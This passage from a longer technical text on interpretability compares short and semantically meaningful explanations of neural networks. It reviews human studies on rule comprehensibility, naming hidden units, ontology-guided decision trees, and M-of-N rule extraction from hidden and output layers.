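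Some of them may also have misread "and". In "he invited friends and colleagues", the word widens the group, but each condition that "and" adds to a rule narrows the set of cases the rule covers. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the test on two topics with people who had first passed a quiz on the logical meaning. The preference disappeared for cities (τ = −0.03) but persisted for mushrooms (0.28). The stricter quiz also excluded many more people (44% instead of 13% for mushrooms), so the second group may have differed in other ways.

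In a further test, people rated how relevant individual conditions were. For cities, people tended to prefer the rule whose best condition was rated more relevant (τ = 0.31). A longer rule has more chances to include a condition that seems relevant. When people could see how reliable each rule was and how many cases it covered, they favoured the more reliable one, and the number of cases had no detectable effect on their choice.

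The participants never had to apply a rule or predict anything with it, so these results don't show that people understand longer rules better. The results are also compatible with the extra seconds that Lage and colleagues measured, since a person can take longer over a rule and still find it more convincing. They do undermine the use of approval as a substitute for understanding, and the assumption that readers will favour the shortest explanation. The participants were not experts, and Fürnkranz and colleagues call for replication in other subjects. However, they cite a 1993 study by Kononenko in which doctors rejected rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred explanations that showed the weight of every attribute.

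A longer rule may convince people because it describes the subject more fully. "It has a trunk" is enough to tell an elephant from other animals, but a fuller description would add tusks, large ears and thick grey skin. That description can mislead someone who wants to follow a network's decision. If the network responds only to the trunk, the longer rule is wrong about the network even though it is accurate about elephants, and it would wrongly suggest that the network could still recognise an elephant whose trunk is not in the picture.

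### The case for short explanations

People can keep only a limited number of items in mind, about seven by George Miller's estimate, which Lage and colleagues cite. But an item can be a familiar group. A reader who recognises the American agencies in the letters CIAFBINSA has three items to remember instead of nine. The estimate therefore sets no fixed limit on the length of a rule. It also matters less when the rule stays in view, as it did in Lage and colleagues' experiments. When Muggleton and colleagues measured comprehensibility, people had to put the rules away before the test, so each additional rule gave them more to remember.

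A search through short rules is also less likely to find one that fits by luck, because there are fewer of them. Suppose a network has 100 on-or-off inputs but answers yes or no by coin toss. There are 200 possible rules that say yes exactly when one literal is true, and about 1.3 million that require three literals together. Each rule has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten answers in a row, so on average about 0.2 one-literal rules and 1,260 three-literal rules will match all ten. Someone who searches through the longer rules is almost certain to find one that matches all ten answers but explains nothing. Short rules also tend to cover more cases, as Fürnkranz and colleagues note, which makes estimates of their quality more reliable.

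Finally, errors are easier to find in a short explanation. Suppose someone writes "at least 3 of 5" in DNF and forgets one of the ten trios. The list is wrong only when exactly those three inputs are on, because any fourth input completes another trio. That is one case out of 32, so the faulty list has a fidelity of 97% if all cases are equally common. A reader would have to check the list against all ten possible trios to notice the gap. The M-of-N version avoids this error because it doesn't list the trios.

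## Whether the terms of an explanation mean anything to the reader

An explanation has semantic comprehensibility if its terms stand for things that its reader can recognise and reason with. "The lamp is lit when exactly one switch is up" is semantically comprehensible to anyone who knows what a switch is. A rule for an image classifier might be "the photograph shows a kitchen if unit 7 is above 0.3, unit 12 is above 0.5 and unit 40 is not above 0.2". This rule has only three literals, and a person with a list of the activations could apply it in seconds. But someone who knows nothing about those units could not apply it to a photograph, or work out what would have to change in the kitchen for the network to stop recognising it.

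An explanation can therefore be small or large, and its terms can be familiar or not, in any combination:

| | Terms the reader knows | Terms the reader doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Small | "Exactly one of the two switches is up" | Three literals about units 7, 12 and 40 |
| Large | A list of the 512 ways in which an odd number of ten switches can be up | A printout of a network's 20,486 weights |

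A program that looks for short rules would score the kitchen rule very highly. It would give the long list of switches a lower score, but the list is easier to fix, because "an odd number of switches are up" can replace it without anyone having to learn more about switches. Improving the kitchen rule requires experiments on the network to find out what the three units respond to.

Suppose someone does this and labels the units "stove", "sink" and "bed". The rule becomes "there is a stove and a sink but no bed", which is easy to reason with and plausible as a description of a kitchen, but would be just as plausible if the labels were wrong. The rule's fidelity is calculated from the activations and doesn't depend on the labels, so even a fidelity of 100% is no evidence that they are right. Each label needs its own test. If each is right for 90% of photographs, and the errors are independent,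 all three are right for only about 73%.

A term such as "Marfan syndrome" may be familiar to doctors but not to their patients. In *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues call a term public for a group of people if it is part of the background knowledge of everyone in the group, and private otherwise.

### What a familiar name adds to a rule

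Schmid and colleagues tested the difference on 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in Prolog. (Muggleton and colleagues reported from the same experiment that slower students tended to score lower.) The students saw a family tree and the definition of a relation called "p", then answered seven questions about who stood in that relation to whom. The relation was grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent or ancestor. Some students read definitions that used "mother" and "father", while others read definitions that used "q1" and "q2" and saw an abstract version of the tree.

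Some definitions also used a helper term that meant "parent" but was named "p1". This term reduced the definition of great-grandparent from eight rules to three.

Average scores were higher with familiar names for all four relations, but the difference was significant only for grandfather, at about 1.6 points out of 7 (p = 0.03), and that difference depended on whether the definition included the unnamed helper. The helper had no general benefit. The best sign that it helped was for great-grandparent, where it saved the most text, but only among students who had unfamiliar names and had not yet tried to name the relation (p = 0.09).

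The students also had to say what "p" meant. Those who named it correctly scored significantly higher on every relation:

| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Mean score with correct name | Mean score with wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

This doesn't show that finding the name caused the better score, since able students may do both well. Schmid and colleagues asked some students to name the relation before the questions and others afterwards. They expected the first group to do better, but it had no general advantage. However, the students had to come up with the name themselves, and many got it wrong. Some called the grandparent relation "grandfather", which is too narrow, and some called the ancestor relation "related", which is too broad.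 Someone who relies on "related" will wrongly say that the ancestor relation holds between cousins.

For three of the four relations, students with the wrong name still averaged more than 5 out of 7. They had the tree and the definition in front of them, so they could work through the rules line by line without realising what the rules defined. A reader with a table of activations could work through the kitchen rule in the same way.

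In a pilot study with 16 computer science students at Imperial College London, 13 answered every question correctly, and familiar names made little difference. But about a third of these students made notes, and some of them had named the relations themselves before answering, without being told to.

A program can supply names too. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models successfully named unnamed terms in logical rules in most of the cases tested, even without examples. Researchers also use language models to label parts of other networks, which is harder. A reader can infer "parent" from the words "mother" and "father" in the definition of "p1", but a hidden unit is defined by a list of weights on other units or on pixels, so whoever names it usually has to guess from examples of what activates it.

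### Naming the activations behind a decision

Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, asked five people to name activations in a network that recognises 200 species of bird. The researchers studied 12 of the species. The network had a layer of 4,096 features, far too many to name, so for each species the researchers trained a small network that compresses this layer into five numbers. A weighted sum of the five reproduces the original network's score for the species, and replacing the original scores with these sums barely changed accuracy.

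Each photograph's explanation was the smallest set of activations that supplied at least 90% of the evidence for the species. This left 1,502 activations for 691 photographs, or about 2.2 each, so the explanations are excellent if judged by size alone.

The annotators saw each activation as a heat map, a copy of the photograph with the responsible region highlighted. They sorted the maps for each species into groups that made sense to them and named the groups, typically with terms like "eye", "crown" and "open wing". They could leave out any map they couldn't interpret, and they were instructed not to create a group for only one or two images.

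For most species, the annotators left roughly 20% to 40% of the activations unnamed. Most photographs had at least one named activation, but for most annotators, fewer than half had every activation named. Some of the unnamed heat maps highlighted the edge of the picture or a patch of background. Others were clear enough but had too few similar maps to form a group. In most cases either all five annotators named a map or none did, so individual taste was not the main reason maps went unnamed.

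When Hamidi-Haines and colleagues matched each group from one annotator with at most one group from another, 78% of the maps that both had named fell into matching groups. This rose to 91% when one group could match several. But only 57% of the matches, weighted by the number of maps, had equivalent names, such as "beak" and "nose". The figure was 98% under a lenient standard that required one name to cover only part of the other, so that "wing" matched "wing and eye".

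The five numbers did not correspond well to the named concepts. If we label each number with the name an annotator used most often for its maps, the label is correct for only about half of the maps that annotator named (48% to 58%, depending on the annotator). A rule such as "the third number is high" would therefore have no single meaning for these readers, even though that number is one of the few that determine the decision.

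Incomplete names can still be useful. One annotator's names reduced the explanation for 88% of the photographs of black-capped vireos to "eye". Someone who knows birds can then ask whether the eye is enough to identify the species, which they could not have asked about an unnamed number. But a heat map shows only where the evidence is, so the network may have responded to the eye itself or to the white feathers around it. The annotators also did not have to predict the network's answers, so the study measured whether people recognise the terms, not whether they can reason correctly with them.

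### Predicting which image activates a unit

People may have a good idea of what activates a unit without being able to put it into words. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They showed participants reference images that strongly activated one part of an image classifier, then asked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly.

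Participants were right 82% of the time when the references were synthetic images generated to produce a high activation, and 92% of the time when the references were ordinary photographs. Guessing would give 50%. The photographs were only meant as a baseline, so the result counted against the synthetic images, which researchers had widely used to interpret units.

In a second experiment, reported in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues had people decide which of two patches of a photograph would change a unit's activation more if covered. People were right 60% of the time without reference images and 66% to 68% of the time with them. We can't compare these percentages directly with the earlier ones because the tasks differ. But the gain from the references was small, and the second task is closer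 to what someone needs to follow a decision, because it involves identifying what in the image produces the activation.

Newer networks have not been easier to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) collected more than 130,000 responses from people about units in nine networks. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) used an automatic score that correlates with human performance to rate more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have units that scored as less interpretable.

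### Names that fit only the strongest activations

People usually name a unit by looking at the images that activate it most, which can produce a convincing name that is wrong for most of the unit's activity. Suppose a unit's activation is 1 when a photograph contains a wheel, 0.5 when it contains a clock and 0 otherwise. Out of 1,000 photographs, 50 contain a wheel, 200 contain a clock and none contains both. The 20 strongest activations all come from wheels, so someone looking at them will call the unit a wheel detector. They will also score perfectly on a test where they pick which of two photographs activates the unit, if one has a very high activation and the other has none.

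Now suppose a rule uses the literal "this unit is above 0.3", which is true for 250 photographs, only 50 of which contain a wheel. A reader who takes the literal to mean "there is a wheel" is wrong about four out of five of those photographs. Yet the name still has a fidelity of 80% to the literal, because the two also agree on the 750 photographs that contain neither object. If the threshold were 0.7, the name would fit perfectly. So a name checked at one threshold may not be valid at another, and a fair check has to include examples from the whole range that the literal covers.

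The weaker activations matter, because the next layer receives them too. Over the 1,000 photographs, clocks produce twice as much total activation as wheels (100 against 50). The formula "wheel or clock" describes the literal exactly, and programs can search for such formulas.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports a related problem in BERT, a language model from Google. The sentences that most strongly activated a unit often had an obvious theme when they came from a single collection of texts, but the same unit could seem to have a different theme in another collection. Someone who looked at only one collection would have a clear name for the unit and no reason to doubt it.

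### Explanations in a vocabulary chosen beforehand

Another approach is to choose the vocabulary first and look for an explanation that uses it. The vocabulary can come from an ontology, which lists the concepts in a domain and states how they are related, for example that every oak is a tree. Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, point out that such knowledge can also make explanations shorter. Suppose one rule classifies a picture as a park if it contains an oak and a bench, and another does so if it contains a maple and a bench. A single rule about trees and benches can replace both. The new rule also covers pines, so somebody would have to check whether the network treats them the same way.

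Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, used ontologies to change the questions in a decision tree. They started from Trepan, a program that builds a tree to imitate a network by having the network label examples. At each branch, Trepan generally chooses the feature with the highest information gain, which means the one that most reduces uncertainty about the network's answer. Their version, Trepan Reloaded, multiplies the gain by a weight that is larger for more general concepts:

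weight = log(number of concepts the feature covers) ÷ log(number of concepts in the ontology)

The number of concepts a feature covers includes the feature itself and an empty concept at the bottom of the hierarchy. In a small example with 13 concepts, "entity" covers 12 and has a weight of about 0.97, while "loan applicant" covers 2 and has a weight of about 0.27. If a feature with the lower weight has a gain of 0.20 and one with the higher weight has a gain of 0.10, Trepan would choose the first. Trepan Reloaded multiplies each gain by its weight, which gives 0.054 and 0.097, so it chooses the second. A feature that is missing from the ontology has a weight of 0, so the tree can't use it.

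Confalonieri and colleagues tested the trees on 63 volunteers, whom they recruited among students, friends and acquaintances. The trees imitated one network that decided on loans and another that diagnosed heart disease. The volunteers did not know which trees came from which program, and had four tasks:

- classify a case with the tree;
- judge a statement about the tree, such as whether a woman's level of education can affect the decision;
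- name an action that would change the outcome for a particular person;
- compare two trees and say which was easier to understand.

The table gives the results for the first three tasks.

| Task | Correct, Trepan | Correct, Trepan Reloaded | Time, Trepan | Time, Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87% | 94% | 43 s | 24 s |
| Judge a statement | 78% | 90% | 28 s | 21 s |
| Name an action | 49% | 67% | 117 s | 58 s |

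People rated the trees from Trepan Reloaded as easier to understand. Fidelity fell only slightly, from 92.75% to 92.64% for loans and from 89.25% to 88.17% for heart disease.

These improvements are large, but it is hard to say how much the meaning of the terms contributed. The trees from Trepan Reloaded were slightly smaller, although the benefit for classifying cases and judging statements remained after a statistical adjustment for size. They also used different features, and those in the ordinary loan trees, such as being married or self-employed, were not obscure. The study is therefore good evidence that the choice of features affects how well people use a tree, but weaker evidence about the difference between known and unknown terms.

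The loan ontology had no concepts for credit history or education, so Trepan Reloaded could not use them in its trees. The fidelity figures also don't reflect this omission. If the network relied on credit history, nobody could have learned this from the tree, however well they understood it. One of the small loan trees instead began with a question about gender. Applicants can't usefully act on that, though they can sometimes improve their credit history.

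General concepts, such as "entity", can also be unfamiliar. Sarker and colleagues had a program look for descriptions that fitted three pictures of outdoor warehouses but not three of indoor ones. They used the labels that came with the pictures in place of a real network's answers. The program found ten descriptions, including "contains a window", "contains a road" and "contains a SelfConnectedObject". "SelfConnectedObject" is the ontology's name for an object that is in one piece. Roads count as such objects, so the description is correct within the ontology, but most people would not know how to interpret it.

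Trepan Reloaded treats the network as a black box. In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite instead looked for an ontology's concepts in a network's activations. They trained three networks to recognise different types of train in drawings. For each of 11 concepts, such as "has a freight wagon", they then trained a small network to detect the concept from a main network's activations. This generally worked best for concepts relevant to the type of train in question.

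But it also worked for "long train" in a network that identifies a type of train whose definition doesn't involve overall length, because most trains of that type in the dataset were long. So a concept can be readable from the activations without being part of what defines the right answer, and this doesn't show whether the network uses the concept. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite don't claim that their justifications match the network's internal process. They compare them to describing a shape in either Cartesian or polar coordinates, where both descriptions are meaningful and plausible, "which is often enough". That may be enough to justify an answer, but not to show how the network reached it.

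### Concepts for which people have no word

All of these methods rely on words that people already have, but nothing in training forces a network to use the categories those words describe. If it uses a distinction that nobody has named, every familiar label for it will be at least slightly wrong. The activations that all five bird annotators left unnamed might be examples of this, though they might equally be noise.

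One reply is that people can learn new concepts. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite note that we often reason well about a subject before we have terms for it, and can describe what we were doing once someone teaches us the terms. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach people concepts from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its activations for patterns associated with its choice of moves, and kept those that human games did not already account for and that another program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters worked on chess positions that involved these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then all did better on new positions.

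This is encouraging, but four players is a very small sample, and practice may account for some of the gain. The grandmasters also learned from examples, without a definition. Choosing the right move does not prove that they had the same concept as AlphaZero. Players of the Island Game also often found winning moves, though none of them could describe the strategy well.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for concepts that people have no words for in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They taught a language model a new word that controls the length of its answers. This is evidence that a new word can help people control a model, but it doesn't show that they understand what the model associates with the word. Testing that would require teaching people the word and checking whether they can apply it to new cases, including ones with weak activations.

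New words also take time to learn. A word for "wheel or clock" would be easy because it combines two things people already know. But if the average word took ten minutes, learning one for each of the 4,096 features in the layer of the bird network would take about 680 hours, or 17 working weeks. People could feasibly learn words for a few components that matter in many decisions, but hardly for a whole network.

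## Rules that describe a single hidden unit

A good name for a hidden unit doesn't explain how the network computes the unit's activation. An exact explanation would list the unit's weights, and there are often hundreds of them. Rule extraction tries to replace this list with a short condition on the unit's inputs, such as "unit 40 is on if at least 3 of these 5 literals are true", where "on" means that the unit's activation is above a chosen threshold.

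M-of-N rules are a natural choice because each of them is itself a simple unit. Take the rule "at least 3 of A, B, not C and D", where the four inputs are 0 or 1. "Not C" is worth 1 − C, so the rule is satisfied when

A + B + (1 − C) + D ≥ 3, which is the same as A + B − C + D ≥ 2.

This rule describes a unit with weights of 1, 1, −1 and 1 and a threshold of 2. We can write any M-of-N rule as such a unit, with weights of equal size.

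Some hidden units can't be described exactly by an M-of-N rule. *Layerwise Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Deep Neural Networks* (Odense, 2019) gives the example of a unit with weights of 2, 0.6 and 0.6 that is on when the weighted sum is above 1. The first input can turn it on alone, and the other two can do so together. An M-of-N rule can't express this because it counts every literal on its list equally. The rule "at least 2 of the 3 inputs are on" is right in seven of the eight cases, failing when only the first input is on. The rule "the first input is on" is also right in seven, failing when only the other two are on.

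In 1993 Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik extracted M-of-N rules from what they called knowledge-based networks. They set a network's initial weights from rough rules about the subject, trained it, and then read refined rules from the adjusted weights. Mark Craven later used M-of-N rules as the questions in Trepan's decision trees.

M-of-N rules can describe hidden units more accurately than plain lists of conditions. Odense extracted rules from 12 small two-layer networks that had learned logical functions such as "and" and "exclusive or". Rules in which every literal had to be true disagreed with the hidden units 17% to 36% of the time. With M-of-N rules, the error fell in all 12 networks, to between 10% and 16%. Some error was unavoidable because the units in these networks switch on partly at random.

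### Searching for the best rule

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, used M-of-N rules to find out whether the hidden units of deeper networks have descriptions that are both short and accurate. Their procedure for a single unit has five steps:

1. Choose a threshold for the unit, which turns its activation into a literal. They take the threshold with the highest information gain about the network's final answer.
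2. Choose a threshold for each of the unit's inputs in the same way, but with the highest information gain about the unit's own literal.
3. Negate the literal of every input that has a negative weight.
4. Put the literals in order of the size of their weights, largest first.
5. Take the first N literals, for every possible N, and try every M from 1 to N. Add the two trivial rules "always on" and "always off", and keep the rule with the lowest loss.

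Odense illustrates the first step with a unit whose activations are 0.5 and 0 for two inputs where the network answers yes, and −1.5 for one where it answers no. A threshold at 0 separates the yes answers from the no answer perfectly, so no other threshold can have a higher gain.

The fourth step makes the search manageable. A unit with 25 inputs has about 419 million possible M-of-N rules if any inputs may be on the list, but only 327 if the list must follow the order of the weights. Odense proves that searching in this order finds the most accurate rule if the inputs are 0 or 1 and every combination is equally common. But real inputs are usually correlated. If two neighbouring pixels almost always agree, the second adds little to a rule that already contains the first, however large its weight, and an input further down the order may be more useful.

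The loss in the fifth step combines error and complexity:

L = E + βC

E is the error, which is 1 minus the rule's fidelity to the unit on the test inputs. The number β sets how heavily complexity counts. For a unit with n inputs,

C = log(M × binom(N, M)) ÷ log(K × binom(n, K))

where binom(N, M) is the number of ways to choose M items from N, and K is (n + 1)/2, rounded up. The top line contains the number of literals that the rule would need in disjunctive normal form (DNF). The bottom line contains the largest number that any M-of-N rule for that unit could need, so C runs from 0 to 1.

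### A unit with 25 inputs

Odense and d'Avila Garcez worked through an example from a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at many positions in a picture. The network recognises types of clothing in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures. Its first hidden layer has 784 units for each set of weights, and each unit receives a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. They looked only at the unit with the highest information gain, unit 96, which is near the edge of the picture. The unit's threshold is 0.0004, so the literal means little more than that the unit is active.

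For 25 inputs, K is 13, and the longest possible rule in DNF has 13 × 5,200,300 = 67,603,900 literals. The table shows the three rules the search found as the complexity penalty increased, with the loss for three values of β.

| Rule | Literals in DNF | C | E | L, β = 0 | L, β = 0.1 | L, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 13 | 6,435 | 0.49 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.074 | 0.511 |
| 3 of 4 | 12 | 0.14 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.057 | 0.181 |
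| 1 of 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The paper prints these errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but the percent signs are almost certainly misprints. Odense equates an error of 0.061 with an accuracy of 93.9% for another unit of the same kind. The paper also gives an average error of "0.013%" for the output layer of a digit-reading network, but its results table gives an accuracy of 98.7%, which is an error of 0.013. So the three rules for unit 96 are probably wrong about 2.5%, 4.3% and 13% of the time.

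Of the three, the 3-of-4 rule has the lowest loss for any β between about 0.05 and 0.63. It is a natural compromise, because its fidelity is less than two percentage points below that of the longest rule, while shortening it to a single literal would lower fidelity by almost nine more. Odense suggests looking for such a bend in the graph of error against complexity. If the graph is a straight line, there is no obvious place to stop simplifying.

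The complexity score C is an imperfect measure of how much a person has to read. A rule that requires all 13 of 13 literals has a complexity of 0.14, the same as the 3-of-4 rule, though its list is more than three times as long. The 5-of-13 rule also has 13 literals, but its complexity is 0.49 because the formula counts the alternatives that DNF would spell out. A person can understand "at least 5 of these 13" without seeing those alternatives.

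We also learn very little about the network's decision from unit 96. Its literal has an information gain of 0.015. If that is in bits, the literal removes about half a percent of the 3.3 bits of uncertainty about which of ten equally common types of clothing the network will choose. The same set of weights has 783 other units, whose activations the network combines in later layers, so a reader could understand the 3-of-4 rule fully and still have followed almost none of the decision.

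### Results by layer

Odense and d'Avila Garcez then compared three networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, another standard collection. Each had two convolutional layers, a third layer of 128 units and an output layer with one unit per digit. The first network used rectification in its convolutional layers. The second used the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), a function that flattens out at −1 and 1. The third also used rectification, but they trained its first three layers without labels, as an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input), and then trained only the output layer to classify digits. They tested each layer's rules on the network's true activations from the previous layer, so errors in one layer's rules could not affect the next.

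The lowest error that any rule achieved in a given layer was about the same in the first two networks, but the rules for the tanh network's hidden layers could be made much shorter before their error rose. In both networks, the third layer had much worse rules than the two before it, and only the output layer had rules that Odense and d'Avila Garcez considered both accurate and comprehensible. Some of these needed only 3 of the 128 units, and accuracy was often above 99%.

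They checked the output layer of two more networks, one for clothing and one that recognises 40 people from the Olivetti collection of photographs. In the table, accuracy means agreement with the network. The last column is a rough estimate, calculated from the average complexity, of the smallest number of units that a rule could list.

| Network | Inputs to each output unit | β | C | Accuracy | Units listed, at least |
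|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 256 | 0 | 0.03 | 100% | about 8 |
| Faces | 256 | 0.1 | 0.024 | 99.9% | about 6 |
| Digits | 128 | 0 | 0.7 | 99.6% | about 90 |
| Digits | 128 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 98.7% | about 8 |
| Clothing | 1,024 | 0 | 0.28 | 99.3% | about 285 |
| Clothing | 1,024 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 98.8% | about 60 |

A small penalty makes the rules much shorter and lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the complexities of different layers are not comparable, because C is relative to the number of inputs. At a value of 0.06, a rule lists about 8 units in the network for digits and about 60 in the one for clothing. Sixty out of 1,024 is a small proportion, but a person cannot grasp a rule such as "at least 31 of these 60".

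The accuracies are also less impressive than they look, because a rule that ignores the input can score highly. If ten digits are equally common, the rule "it is never a 3" agrees with the network's output for 3 about 90% of the time. With 40 people, the equivalent rule for one person agrees 97.5% of the time. The rules for digits still reduce the error substantially, from about 10% to 1.3%.

The autoencoder gave almost the opposite result. Its third layer had better rules than in the other two networks, but its output layer had no accurate rule of any complexity. (The paper's abstract lists autoencoders among the networks whose output layer is easy to explain, but its results section and Odense's thesis both report this failure.) The output layer had the same task in all three networks, so being next to the answer can't be what makes it easy to describe. In the first two networks, the third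 layer learned together with the output layer and could adapt to it. In the autoencoder, the third layer learned to reproduce pictures, and the output layer had to use what that layer had learned.

### Three reasons why rules fail for hidden units

Many researchers had already concluded that rules for hidden units were a dead end, and Odense and d'Avila Garcez cite a 2017 paper by Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton as an example. The argument against such rules relies on the fact that networks spread their concepts over many units. Some of its three premises are better supported than others.

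The first premise is that many weak inputs matter jointly. If inputs vary independently, 100 inputs with a tenth of the weight typically move the sum as much as one input with the full weight, because their variances add up and 100 × (1/10)² = 1. An M-of-N rule must either leave out the weak inputs, which ignores a large part of what determines the activation, or count each of them as much as the strong input, which is then only one of 101 conditions.

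Odense and d'Avila Garcez believe this is the main reason for the poor rules in the third layer. They infer it from the size of the errors and did not test it separately. One could test it by fixing the unlisted inputs at their averages and counting how often the unit's literal changes.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez's best evidence comes from the output layer. They slightly altered 1,000 pictures of digits to mislead the network, which misread every one. When they replaced the output layer with extracted rules, 376 answers were right. They present this as a possible defence against such attacks, but it also shows how the rules fail as explanations. The rules disagreed with the network on at least those 376 pictures, so their fidelity was at most 62%, compared with about 99% on ordinary pictures. Odense suggests that inputs which hardly matter on ordinary pictures can override the important ones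 if something pushes them all in the same direction.

According to the second premise, thresholds discard magnitude. Let a unit have two inputs, A and B, which take any value between 0 and 1, and let it be on when A + B is above 1. With a threshold of 0.5 for each input, these two cases look identical:

| A | B | A above 0.5 | B above 0.5 | A + B | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | yes | no | 1.1 | on |
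| 0.6 | 0.2 | yes | no | 0.8 | off |

No rule using only these two literals can be right in both cases. If A and B are independent and all values are equally common, the best possible fidelity is 75%. The loss of information therefore limits fidelity however complex the rule is, a pattern that Odense and d'Avila Garcez found in hidden layers. Adding thresholds reduces the error. With k equal intervals for each input, the smallest possible error is 1/(2k), so it falls from 25% with two intervals to 12.5% with four and 5% with ten, but ten intervals require nine literals for each input.

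The difference between the tanh and rectified networks fits this premise. Tanh maps all large sums to nearly 1, so a single threshold discards less information. Odense and d'Avila Garcez offer a related explanation, that units in the tanh network may have fewer marginally relevant inputs.

The third premise is that a unit need not stand for a concept. In the network for faces, Odense found that the following rule agrees with the network on every photograph for person 32:

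at least 3 of: unit 71 on, unit 154 on, unit 228 off, unit 238 off, unit 246 off

The rule is easy to use. It can also explain why the network did not choose person 32, because it fails exactly when at least 3 of the 5 opposite literals are true. To learn what the literals mean, Odense made heat maps of the regions that influenced them. The maps for unit 154 included the jaw and the area around an eye, but they differed from one photograph to another, and the shoulders were important for all the units. Synthetic images designed to activate the units showed vague outlines of faces. Odense calls these results preliminary and the images too vague for precise analysis. So the rule has size comprehensibility and, on these photographs, 100% fidelity, but its terms have no clear meaning.

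The experiments on digits are relevant to the first two premises, which explain why a rule would be long or inaccurate. They aren't relevant to the third, because neither E nor C depends on what a unit represents. A unit with no accurate rule might still respond to something people recognise. For example, a unit that responds only to cats might need hundreds of inputs to do so.

### Better searches and other kinds of rule

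Poor rules are weak evidence against rule extraction if a better search would have found good ones. To check whether their search was missing better rules, Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared it with CORELS, a program that finds provably optimal lists of if-then rules within set limits. They could do this only for small networks, because CORELS ran out of memory on one with 25 hidden units and 58 inputs.

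| Layer | CORELS: complexity | CORELS: accuracy | M-of-N: complexity | M-of-N: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, layer 1 | 0.124 | 93.4% | 0.131 | 90.3% |
| Cars, layer 2 | 0.053 | 99.05% | 0.057 | 98.4% |
| Proteins, layer 1 | 0.165 | 91.6% | 0.189 | 90.2% |

In the first layer of the network for cars, the M-of-N rule makes almost 50% more errors than the optimal rules (9.7% against 6.6%), although the paper describes M-of-N rules as only marginally worse. A better search would therefore help, but even the optimal rules for this layer are wrong about one time in 15. The comparison doesn't show what better thresholds would achieve, because someone has to choose the thresholds before running CORELS.

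Another possibility is that single units are the wrong literals. Odense tried principal component analysis, a standard method that replaces a layer's units with uncorrelated weighted combinations of them. This made the autoencoder's output layer, which previously had no accurate rules, much easier to describe. It also made the other networks' output layers hard to describe, although they had good rules before. Odense calls this intriguing but inconclusive. Still, the choice of literals must have caused at least part of the autoencoder's failure, because the network itself had not changed. But a combination of 128 units is even harder to name than one unit, so a shorter rule of this kind may be no easier to understand.

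The networks were also small, with at most four layers. These results, from 2019 and 2020, are evidence about simple classifiers and don't show what happens in the much larger networks people use now. The search alone is an obstacle, because a unit with 128 inputs has about 8,000 rules to test and one with 4,096 inputs has about 8.4 million. Weak inputs can also add up to more in larger networks, unless training leaves most of their weights close to zero.

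### Retraining a network so that rules fit it

If thresholds lose too much information, researchers can change the network so that they lose less. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017) retrained tanh networks in two ways in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*. They added a penalty that pushes activations towards −1 or 1, so that each unit behaves like a switch. They also removed connections one at a time, retraining after each removal and restoring the connection if accuracy fell by more than 1%.

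They tested this on 20 networks with three hidden layers, each of which had perfectly learned a known logical function. One function was true when inputs 1, 3 and 5 were on, or when input 2 was on and inputs 0, 3, 4 and 5 were off. In the original network for this function, the rules for the relevant units in the first hidden layer contained 35 literals in total, and one unit needed five alternatives. After both kinds of retraining, the rules contained 8 literals in total, and none had more than two.

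The two kinds of retraining partly conflict. When González and colleagues only removed connections, the remaining units took on more of the computation and their activations spread out over the whole range, so rules that used a single threshold at 0 became clearly less accurate. When they also applied the penalty, the activations stayed near the extremes and one threshold was enough, but they could remove far fewer connections. This directly supports the premise about thresholds, because the same kind of rule worked well or poorly depending on how close the units were to on-off behaviour.

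The method failed on parity, the task of detecting whether an odd number of inputs are on. When González and colleagues extracted rules from part of the data, the rules were right about at most half of the remaining cases. An earlier version of their extraction program had recovered the correct rules from a hand-built parity network with very few connections. Rules can therefore describe at least one parity network well, but neither ordinary training nor retraining produced it.

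All 20 networks had learned functions that have an exact logical description, so these tests can't show whether a network for photographs could be treated the same way without losing accuracy. Retraining also produces a different network. El Mekkaoui and colleagues call extraction methods "constrained" if they modify the network or need special training. These methods suit someone who is about to build a network and wants to be able to follow its decisions. They are less useful for finding out why an existing network refused a loan last week, because the rules would describe the retrained network, which may give the same answer for different reasons.

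## Rules that describe a whole network

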